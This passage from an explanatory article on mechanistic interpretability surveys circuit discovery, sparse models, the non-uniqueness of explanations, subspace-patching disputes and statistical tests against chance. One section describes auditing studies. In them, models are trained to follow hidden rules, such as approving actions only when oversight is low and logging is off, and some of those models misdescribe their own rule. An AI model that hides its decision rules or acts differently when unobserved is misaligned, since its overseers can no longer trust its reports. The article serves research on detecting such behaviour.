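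To find a circuit, the researchers learned which nodes they could mean-ablate while keeping the error on a task low. Across 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. One circuit, which closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

Gao and colleagues' best evidence that they had understood a circuit was a successful prediction. One model computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would misjudge nesting in long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

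These circuits are still not ground truth, because the researchers had to find them by pruning. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a member of Anthropic's fellowship programme replicated the main results and then tried the pruning method on a nonsense task. The model had to output "when" after a clause about a woman and "is" after one about a man. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, with "she" and "he", took about 10 nodes.

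A second test used sentences with two people of opposite sexes, in which the model had to choose the pronoun for the first person mentioned. A circuit can do this by using the first person's sex, or by using the second person's sex and choosing the opposite pronoun. This shortcut always fails when both people are of the same sex, but the whole model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 in those cases. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target error. Many of those runs found only the shortcut, which can't be how the whole model does the task.

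The replication used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation used in the original study, and its author thinks mean ablation might have been more faithful. The results therefore count against the pruning procedure more than against sparse training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) provides separate support for sparse training. It finds that many individual weights in sparse models have a recognisable function, and that far fewer do in ordinary models.

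A larger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with connections that translate between their internal signals. When they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

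### Planting mechanisms and testing investigators

Researchers can also add a known mechanism to a model that already does other things. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes planting extra pathways in language models while checking that every decision the models normally make stays the same. An intervention that changes the answer through one of these pathways produces the expected result by a route the model doesn't normally use.

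*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a smaller test of the transcoders behind attribution graphs, using a toy model of Boolean logic with a known circuit. It shows that a transcoder whose features write to many layers can reproduce the model's behaviour but get the mechanism wrong, replacing a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. The same thing may have happened when the chain of Copenhagen features collapsed into the first layer, although nobody knows the true circuit there.

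In a blind test, the investigator doesn't know what the researchers have built into the model. For *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, to answer yes or no according to hidden rules, each using one to four of an input's ten fields. For instance, a model might approve an action only when oversight is low and logging is off. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a different rule.

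An AI agent saw ten inputs and a language model's answers to them, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the model's answers to 90 more inputs. When models gave truthful explanations of their behavior, asking them for those explanations worked at least as well as any tool. When they did not, gradient-based methods raised the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

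The agent may have used the circuit information badly, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. When Zhong and colleagues examined the tools' outputs directly, they found that gradients tended to pick out the fields that determined the answer, while the other tools' outputs mostly reflected the identity and value of the field being examined. The circuit tracer also used transcoders trained on the original model, and these may have missed what the extra training added.

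*Pando* tests whether a tool helps someone discover a rule, which is closer to what safety auditors need than a list of correct edges. But the researchers know only which rule each model follows, not which components carry it out, so they can't tell whether circuit tracing found the right components. Tests in which investigators look for a behaviour trained into a model are often called auditing games. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that their results can vary greatly with how the researchers trained the model, and that a tool that helps with planted behaviours may not help with ones that arise naturally.

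## Does full access to a language model single out one circuit?

Researchers have much more access to an open language model than to the brain of a person in a scanner, so someone might doubt that circuit research can learn from brain imaging. They know every connection in the model and can record its internal signals exactly. They can also alter any part, undo the change and run the same prompt again, which nobody can do with a person's brain.

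This access removes several problems that affected DCM. Researchers record the signals directly instead of through blood flow, so slow blood vessels can't make a signal appear late. There is almost no measurement noise. No hidden region can drive two recorded ones, because researchers can record everything. The direction of influence is also known, since signals in a transformer pass only from earlier layers to later ones.

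Researchers with full access to a model still have to decide how to divide it up, which prompts make up a task, and how to describe what the parts compute. They also can't run every experiment. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so there are about 2 × 10^43 sets of heads to ablate. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) tests only the 14 most influential heads on indirect object identification, in all 16,384 combinations. The Transmitter cites results that the number of interventions needed to fully understand a circuit can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

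Several explanations might fit the evidence even with perfect recordings and unlimited interventions. An explanation is identifiable if unlimited evidence of the available kind would single it out.

### A chip with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried out neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a processor they could observe completely. The chip dates from 1975 and ran early home computers and video games. Another team had photographed it and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny switches) connect, accurately enough to simulate it running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check their results against that knowledge.

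"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Losing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and losing any one of 1,565 made no difference. Another 186 each stopped just one game. These 186 belong to general-purpose parts, such as circuits for adding numbers, so it would be misleading to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

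Other methods also gave plausible but misleading results. Some transistors' activity varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel, although those transistors had no direct role in setting it. Jonas and Kording also averaged activity over patches of the chip, much as a voxel averages over neurons, and applied Granger causality to the averages. This correctly showed that the registers, which store numbers in use, influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

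The methods found real structure in the chip, but they produced nothing like an engineering student's explanation that it fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to the right unit.

Neuroscientists disagreed about how much this matters. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains have backup circuits that compensate for damage and rewire themselves as they learn, whereas a small team designed the chip to exact specifications. Anthony Zador thought the study made explicit what most thoughtful people in the field already believed.

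A language model produces the same internal signals every time it reads the same prompt, like the chip, but training shaped it and it has plenty of redundancy, like the brain. Sejnowski's objection therefore gives little reason to expect language models to be easier to understand than the chip.

But Jonas and Kording's experiments were cruder than circuit research has to be. They simulated only ten seconds of each game. They say that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating one operation, or if they had known to look for an adder. Circuit researchers can isolate an operation, at least roughly, by choosing pairs of prompts that differ in one respect.

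Interventions on the same chip can also answer the narrower question of which transistors influence which others. The method in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022) disturbs one transistor at a time and records which others change. Over the first 64 ticks of the clock, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs of transistors had a causal link. So full access can settle which parts influence which, the question DCM users struggle with, but not what those influences accomplish.

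### One small network, thousands of explanations

Nobody can check every possible explanation of a language model, so *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) used networks small enough to check a large share of their possible explanations. The first network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It had learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

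They looked for explanations in two ways. In the circuit-first approach, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and kept the 85 perfect circuits, those that always gave the right answer. They then tried to read every neuron in each circuit as a logic gate, a simple operation such as AND or OR. A reading of a circuit was valid if each neuron's gate always produced that neuron's value from the values of the neurons feeding into it. The circuits averaged 535.8 valid readings each, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

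In the algorithm-first approach, they began with a formula for XOR and looked for neurons that might hold its intermediate values. They tested each match with interchange interventions, the swaps between two inputs that Gupta and colleagues used to train the InterpBench networks. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

Méloux and colleagues tested only two formulas this way. After removing any mapping that a broader one already covered, they still found 159 mappings between formula and neurons with perfect interchange accuracy. Both formulas had perfect mappings, so the tests did not show which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was.

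### Two readings of the same neurons

A second XOR network shows how incompatible explanations can both pass. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 valid readings of one of its circuits, a circuit with two first-layer neurons. The thresholds they report imply that both neurons become less active as the input contains more 1s. The activity levels in this table are invented but fit those thresholds.

| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | First reading | Second reading | Output |
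|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | not both = 1, neither = 1 | neither = 1, not both = 1 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | not both = 1, neither = 0 | neither = 0, not both = 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | −0.3 | 0.1 | not both = 0, neither = 0 | neither = 0, not both = 0 | 0 |

(Each reading gives neuron 1's value first.)

To treat a neuron as a gate, a researcher has to choose a cut-off above which its activity counts as 1. Neuron 1 means "the inputs are not both 1" if the cut-off is about 0, but "neither input is 1" if the cut-off is 0.32. Neuron 2 has the same two possible meanings, with cut-offs at 0.23 and 0.69.

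In the first reading, neuron 1 represents "not both" and neuron 2 represents "neither". The second reading swaps them. Either way, the rest of the circuit outputs 1 when "not both" is true and "neither" is false, so the circuit computes XOR. No ordinary input can distinguish the two readings.

An intervention could distinguish the two readings. When only one input is 1, we could set neuron 1 to the value it has when both are 1. In the first reading, "not both" becomes false, so the output should change to 0. In the second, "neither" was already false, so the output should stay at 1.

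In this network, interchange interventions ruled out all but four of 56 formulas for XOR, leaving 12 mappings in total. These counts overstate the disagreement, because the four formulas are really two, each written in two ways with some 0s and 1s relabelled. All 12 mappings put the check for two 1s in the same neuron, apparently neuron 2, as in the second reading. But the check for at least one 1 could be in either of two other neurons.

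Some of the ambiguity also comes from insisting on interpreting the neurons as yes-or-no gates. The description "both neurons become less active as the number of 1s rises" is true under either reading, and is arguably better than both.

### Does the problem shrink in larger networks?

Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks of different sizes. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median number of explanations was 38 by the circuit-first approach and 8 by the algorithm-first approach. With five neurons per layer, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. The medians exclude networks for which they found no explanation. The circuit-first figures are underestimates because they had to skip the densest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping.

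Training networks on several tasks had the opposite effect. When networks with three neurons per layer learned to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly up to four gates, with no clear change after that. The researchers had expected a fall because a network that computes more gates should have less spare capacity for each. Language models learn an enormous number of tasks, which might leave fewer explanations for each, but they also have vastly more neurons, and the toy results don't show which effect is larger.

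Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It was too big to search completely, so they searched only the last part, which had two hidden layers of three neurons and received three signals from the layers before it. They found 3,209 valid circuits there. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could connect to any of these, so if one exists, the whole network has at least 3,209. This answers the complaint that the problem depends on toy data, but it's weaker evidence about whether the problem depends on network size, because the part they searched was hardly bigger than the XOR networks.

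*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that circuits are not unique in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers varied the inputs, the search returned circuits that had different edges but were interchangeable. The search was probably returning different members of one large set of equivalent circuits, even though the circuits looked specialised for different inputs.

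Looking inside a network is still worthwhile, because behaviour alone rules out even fewer possible circuits. For *The price of knowing how a network computes*, researchers trained 30 small networks to track whether a sequence had contained an odd or even number of 1s. All 30 were perfectly accurate, but by one criterion the circuit had two units in 10 networks, three units in 19 and four units in 1.

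### When several parts can do the same job

More than one explanation can remain, for either of two reasons. One is underspecification, where the evidence fits accounts that contradict each other, as with the two readings of the XOR neurons. The other is overdetermination, where the model has more than one part that can produce the behaviour.

In a simple case, two edges carry the same information and the model needs only one of them. A circuit with either edge alone can then be perfectly faithful, which is one reason ACDC's result can depend on the order of its search. Neither circuit is wrong, but each is incomplete, and more data wouldn't give us a reason to prefer one.

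Backup components, such as the heads that take over from GPT-2 Small's name movers, also make it harder to single out one circuit. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between layers, which they called the Hydra effect. A circuit that contains only backups might score well because ablating the main heads activates the backups, even though the intact model hardly uses them. Full access helps because researchers can record what each head contributes before they ablate anything.

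Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternatives of this kind in three small language models. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the values they take when the model answers only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as Simba. Changing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

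Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original preference for the right answer was weak (a logit difference below 4), but in only 4 of the 13 where it was stronger. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results.

These subsets needn't be rival mechanisms. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, which could produce the same pattern on its own. If each neuron lowers the logit difference by 1 and the model starts at 3.5, any four neurons will change the answer, and 12 neurons can be split into three separate groups of four. If the model starts at 6.5, it takes seven neurons, and 12 are too few for two separate groups. In both cases, all 12 could belong to a single mechanism.

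### Can any algorithm match any network?

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if researchers can map the network's internal states onto the algorithm's variables so that matching interventions on the two have the same effect. Researchers usually test for this with interchange interventions. The result depends on which maps they allow. Most studies allow only linear maps, in which each variable corresponds roughly to a few directions in the network's activity.

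Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test is uninformative without such a limit. Under fairly mild assumptions, an arbitrarily complicated map can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different internal states in every layer, and that some state in each layer leads to each possible output. Roughly speaking, the map itself can then identify the input from the internal state, run the algorithm, and select a new state that gives the required output.

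They also tried this in practice, using gradient descent to learn the maps. Their algorithm for indirect object identification has one internal variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". Flexible maps matched it perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps gave more sensible results. In the largest model tested, their interchange accuracy rose at about the point in training when the model learned the task, though it was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy.

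The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that weren't in its training data, interchange accuracy was low. Testing on new names is a useful safeguard because it would have shown that the perfect scores came largely from memorisation. In another task, accuracy for one of three algorithms never got far above 50% with any map, probably because the maps weren't flexible enough.

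DCM partly addresses the same problem because model evidence automatically penalises models flexible enough to fit almost any data, whereas causal abstraction has no agreed penalty for complicated maps. Allowing only linear maps works like a prior, and the conclusion is only as good as the reasons for the restriction. Sutter and colleagues suggest deciding case by case whether a linear map is justified.

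### The dispute over subspace patching

Even linear maps can mislead, according to Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They studied subspace patching, in which researchers replace only part of a component's signal, often the part along a single direction. If h is the signal on the current input, h′ is the signal on another input and v is a direction of length 1, the patched signal is

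h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x. Here is what happens on input 1 when the replacement signal comes from input 5:

| Patch | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Along the third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
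| Along the first and second units equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Both patches make the network behave as if the input were 5, but only the third unit normally carries the input to the output. The first unit is disconnected, meaning that its value varies but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0 without patching. The last patch uses the variation in the first unit to switch on the second, creating a pathway that the network never uses on its own.

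Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. They used gradient descent to search for directions that encode which of the two names came first, once in an MLP layer outside the published indirect-object circuit and once in the residual stream.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
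| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

(A fall of more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

Replacing one direction in the MLP layer nearly halved the model's preference, even though replacing the whole layer didn't weaken it at all. Most of this effect vanished when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same removal, and other experiments supported it. The MLP result may explain why researchers can sometimes edit a fact in a layer that doesn't seem to store it, because a small change to the weights can also work through a dormant pathway.

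Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that these effects are facts about the network, and that the test for an illusion also rules out good explanations. In the three-unit network, removing the disconnected part of the third unit's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this direction gives 1.8 instead of 5, so even the correct direction seems to fail the test.

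The toy network in this calculation can't show whether the test works. The remaining direction has a length of only 0.45, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. Rescaling it restores the output of 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 if we treat it the same way, because the network has a single output, which only one direction can affect. In GPT-2 Small's MLP layer, which has 768 outputs, the test gave very different results for the two learned directions.

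Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument about the size of the effect. The learned direction in the MLP layer changed only 4.2% of answers, whereas their own studies routinely achieve much higher interchange accuracy, about 85% in one case. They regard 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already defended using the logit difference as their measure, arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that shifts the logit difference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

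*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares learned directions with whole-state patching at the same site and finds that patching a direction can have the larger effect. This is true even of the direction that Makelov and colleagues trusted (140.7% against 123.6%), so a larger effect doesn't prove that a direction is an illusion. Checking that the patch is no larger than natural changes in the signal won't detect an illusion either, because a patch along one direction is never larger than the full difference between the two signals.

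The two sides partly want different things from an explanation. Wu and colleagues judge it by whether it lets researchers control the model, and a dormant pathway can serve that purpose well. Makelov and colleagues want to know what the model does without intervention. Their objection is convincing for a claim about how GPT-2 Small normally finds the right name, because the whole MLP layer could change without weakening the model's preference for that name.

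### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Even full access to a language model can't single out one strictly unique circuit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out that adding a variable that does nothing, or describing the same signals along different axes, turns one faithful circuit into another. Choosing the smallest circuit removes idle parts, but Méloux and colleagues found that it still left more than one explanation in their networks. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

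A circuit explanation may not need to be unique. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), a response to the microprocessor study, defines a description as faithful if it lets researchers predict the smallest interventions that would change a system's behaviour in a desired way. Under this definition, two different descriptions of the same system could both be faithful.

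This is a reasonable standard as long as researchers say which predictions they need. The two readings of the XOR neurons predict the network's answers to ordinary inputs equally well. But someone planning to edit neuron 1 would have to know which reading was right, because one implies that the edit will change the answer and the other implies that it won't.

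## How can a circuit be tested against chance?

Even if several circuits fit the evidence, researchers can check whether the one they found does better than chance. Chance can easily produce a convincing result, as brain-imaging researchers learned partly from a scan that appeared to show activity in a dead fish's brain.

### The salmon in the scanner

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what each person was feeling. They then tested every voxel for a difference in signal between the photographs and the rest periods, as they would for a human subject. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 showed a significant difference, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

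The voxels appeared active because the scanner's signal is noisy and the researchers ran thousands of tests. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. The researchers counted a voxel as significant if its p-value was below 0.001, so noise alone should produce about 8 significant voxels out of 8,064. If the voxels were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.999^8064, or 99.97%. The researchers also ignored clusters of fewer than three voxels, but this did little to prevent false positives, because neighbouring voxels have similar noise and false positives tend to clump.

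Corrections for multiple comparisons remove the effect. One kind of correction limits the probability of getting any false positives. Its simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here would give 0.05/8,064, or about 0.000006. Bennett and colleagues used a less strict version that accounts for the similarity between neighbouring voxels.

The other kind limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, researchers sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest k for which

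p_(k) ≤ kq/m

They then report the first k findings. At an accepted false discovery rate of q = 0.05, the salmon's 16th voxel would have needed a p-value below 0.0001. No voxels survived either correction, even when the researchers relaxed both limits to 0.25.

Scanner software already included these corrections for multiple comparisons, but many researchers didn't use them. In their journal article on the salmon, Bennett and colleagues reported that 193 of 260 relevant NeuroImage papers from 2008 used them, but only 9 of 42 posters at one conference session did.

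### Explaining untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Several types of methods, including circuit discovery, can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and have learned nothing. The flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues fitted to untrained Pythia models are one example.

The paper demonstrates this with a randomly initialised copy of BERT, an older language model, and 300 sentences from film reviews. The researchers averaged the network's internal signals over each sentence and summarised each layer by its main directions of variation. Many of these correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the internal signals, also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

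The correlations closely resemble the salmon result. The researchers deliberately applied no correction, and they don't expect the correlations to remain significant after one. But the probe would still succeed after a correction. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn that reviews containing "wonderful" tend to be positive. The probe detects a real property of the sentences, but its success doesn't show that the network has learned anything about sentiment.

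The paper therefore proposes comparing the trained network with randomised ones. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to B random networks, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of itself and B random networks, so its chance of coming first would be 1/(B + 1). With 20 random networks that is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 draws are enough for p < 0.05 if the trained network beats all of them. If even one random network matches it, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095. Researchers who test many things need more draws. To test 12 layers with a Bonferroni correction, they would need at least 239 random networks for any layer to pass.

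In the paper's own test, which used 100 random networks, probes for sentiment easily beat random guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on random networks only at the middle layers. A third experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a Pythia model's signals. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation, and the trained layers improved on this only slightly. In versions with randomised layers, however, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layers, clearly below that of the trained model.

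### Choosing what to randomise

A null model, such as a random network, is a system or circuit that lacks the claimed mechanism. The right null model depends on the claim.

| What researchers change | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|
| Randomise all the weights | Whether an untrained network of the same design gives the same result |
| Randomise everything except the word vectors | Whether the result comes from information already in the word vectors |
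| Randomise one block of layers | Whether the result depends on what that block learned |
| Rotate the internal signals at random | Whether the result depends on particular directions, such as single neurons |
| Use a partly trained copy | Whether the result appears only after further training |
| Shuffle the labels | Whether the method finds patterns in meaningless labels |

All three of the paper's experiments used probes, but random networks are harder to use with circuits. An untrained GPT-2 Small would, on average, prefer neither "Mary" nor "John". The whole model and the fully ablated one would both score about zero, so calculating faithfulness would mean dividing by a number close to zero. KL divergence avoids the division, but an untrained model makes similar predictions whatever the prompt, so almost any circuit would match it well. Comparing the proposed circuit with random circuits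 inside the trained model is often more useful.

### Five tests for a circuit

Shi and colleagues developed the most complete set of tests of this kind and applied it to six circuits. Two were compiled from known programs with Tracr, and four came from trained transformers. Of those four, the indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits are from GPT-2 Small, and the induction and docstring circuits are from much smaller models. The induction circuit continues repeated text, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in Python documentation.

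In the first three tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit has some ideal property, so the circuit passes unless the data contradict this. Below, M is the whole model, C is the circuit, C̄ is the model without the circuit, and s is the score on a prompt.

**Equivalence.** If the circuit is as good as the model, each should outscore the other about half the time. With Δ = s(C) − s(M), the null hypothesis is

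|P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < ε

Shi and colleagues set ε to 0.1, so a circuit should outscore the model on 40% to 60% of prompts. The test doesn't measure the size of the difference, so a circuit that scores slightly lower than the model on every prompt fails. A perfect copy would fail too, because it never outscores the model. The compiled circuits are perfect copies by design, so the researchers counted them as equivalent without running the test.

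**Independence.** If the circuit does all the work, removing it should leave a model whose scores are unrelated to the original ones. The null hypothesis is

s(C̄) ⊥ s(M)

where ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". The researchers measured how strongly the two sets of scores depended on each other, then shuffled one set many times to see how much dependence chance would produce.

**Minimality.** A circuit shouldn't contain edges it doesn't need. Let δ(e) be the average change in score from removing edge e. For comparison, the researchers added a random path to the circuit and then removed one of the added edges, e′, which they assumed to be useless. The null hypothesis for each edge in the circuit is

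P(δ(e) > δ(e′)) > q

They set q to 0.9. If the test rejects the null hypothesis, edge e is not clearly more useful than the added edges, so the circuit isn't minimal.

The last two tests are more flexible, and a circuit passes only if the test rejects the null hypothesis. F is the average squared gap between a circuit's score and the model's, so lower is better. R is a random circuit.

**Sufficiency.** The null hypothesis is that the circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits:

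P(F(C) < F(R)) < 0.9

Shi and colleagues used 100 random circuits for each comparison. To pass at the 5% significance level, a circuit has to outperform at least 96 of them.

**Partial necessity.** The null hypothesis is that removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time:

P(F(C̄) > F(R̄)) ≤ 0.9

### How the published circuits did

| Circuit | Equivalence (share of prompts where the circuit outscored the model) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
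|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Met by design | Met (1.00) | Met |
| Induction | Not met (3%) | Met (0.67) | Met |
| Docstring | Not met (10%) | Not met (0.01) | Met |
| Indirect object | Not met (24%) | Not met (0.01) | Not met |
| Greater-Than | Not met (7%) | Not met (below 0.001) | Not met |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit, and about 50% in the Greater-Than circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. They describe the docstring circuit as minimal in the main text, but report in an appendix that fewer than half of its edges mattered significantly more than the random ones.

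All four circuits from trained models passed the sufficiency test against random circuits of some sizes. The indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits even beat random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. All four also passed the partial necessity test when the researchers drew the random circuits from outside the proposed circuit, but the docstring circuit failed when they drew them from the whole model.

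In the partial necessity test, removing the indirect-object or Greater-Than circuit with resampling ablation did more damage than removing the entire model, but this didn't happen with zero ablation. The researchers concluded that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

Passing one of the three ideal tests is fairly weak support for a circuit, because a test with too little data rarely detects a failure. If researchers had tested the indirect-object circuit's equivalence on only ten prompts, and its true chance of outscoring the model on each prompt was 24%, it would have passed about 73% of the time. The induction circuit's independence result may partly reflect this problem, since its dataset contains only 40 passages. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss real failures.

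*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows how to make a negative result more convincing. The paper found no reliable evidence that a model copies rare and common words by different computations. To check that their methods could detect such a difference, the researchers trained small transformers that used different components for two rules, and the methods detected the difference. They also calculated that their main test had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy difference of about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

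### Correcting for thousands of edges

Testing every edge of a circuit, like testing every voxel in a brain scan, increases the chance of a false positive. Shi and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction in the minimality test, dividing the 5% significance level by the number of edges. But a circuit passes this test if no edge fails, so a strict correction makes passing easier, especially for a large circuit.

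Correcting for the number of edges tested has a small effect because each edge was compared with at least 1,000 random edges. With 1,000 random edges and no correction, an edge would count as unnecessary if it beat fewer than about 884 of them. Correcting for 100 tested edges lowers that cut-off only to about 869.

A correction also can't fix a null hypothesis that is false for almost every edge. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measures how strongly pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 are coupled. Against a theoretical null distribution, 47% of the pairs were significant at a threshold that only about 2% should pass by chance. Nearly half of all possible edges would therefore have appeared on the map. The paper instead compares each pair with similar pairs:

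z = (coupling − median coupling) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance from the median, and multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. The paper then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a false discovery rate of 5%. This gives a more useful map, but "significant" now means that an edge is unusually strong for its type. An edge missing from the map may still carry information.

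Researchers have also controlled the false discovery rate for learned features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) compares features with "knockoffs", artificial copies that behave like the originals statistically but have no link of their own to the label. It reports 129 discoveries at a false discovery rate of 10% and interprets this as at most 10% being false. But the limit applies to the average over many repetitions, so more than 10% of any one list could be false. A link to the label also doesn't show that the model uses the feature.

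### Harder comparisons than random edges

Random circuits are easy to beat because they usually miss edges the task needs. If a task needs 50 particular edges and a random circuit includes each edge with 90% probability, it has a 0.5% chance of including all 50. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), circuits for distinguishing living from non-living things were 86 to 94 percentage points more faithful than random ones in four models. A gap that large rules out luck, but a circuit containing only half of the real mechanism might also show a large gap.

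A circuit that beats random circuits may still be one of several that work equally well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports such interchangeable circuits in Pythia. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two units, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. With zero ablation, each unit alone is a perfect circuit. Researchers can distinguish these circuits from the full mechanism by setting A to 1 when the input is 0. The network then outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0.

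Comparing a circuit with one for a different task is a stricter test than comparing it with random components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* made both comparisons on six tasks in five models. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating random components of the same number and type. But with EAP-IG circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit. These circuits shared most of their components, especially MLP layers. A circuit for addition could therefore pass a test against random components mainly because it contains parts that every task needs.

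Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with a gap of 29.4 points, but they varied widely between prompts. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of the prompts typically made up only about 4% of any one circuit. For heads and MLP layers, the figure was 89%.

Claims that two models share a circuit also need a chance baseline. If two circuits each contain a random 30% of the edges, their expected Jaccard overlap is about 0.18. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) compared circuits from versions of a small transformer trained to predict steps in mathematical proofs. The overlap between groups of connections was sometimes close to a random baseline. The overlap between the ten highest-scoring attention heads looked high, but it fell sharply when they broke ties at random. A fixed rule for ties can select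 the same heads in both models even if other heads have the same scores.

### Guarantees instead of tests

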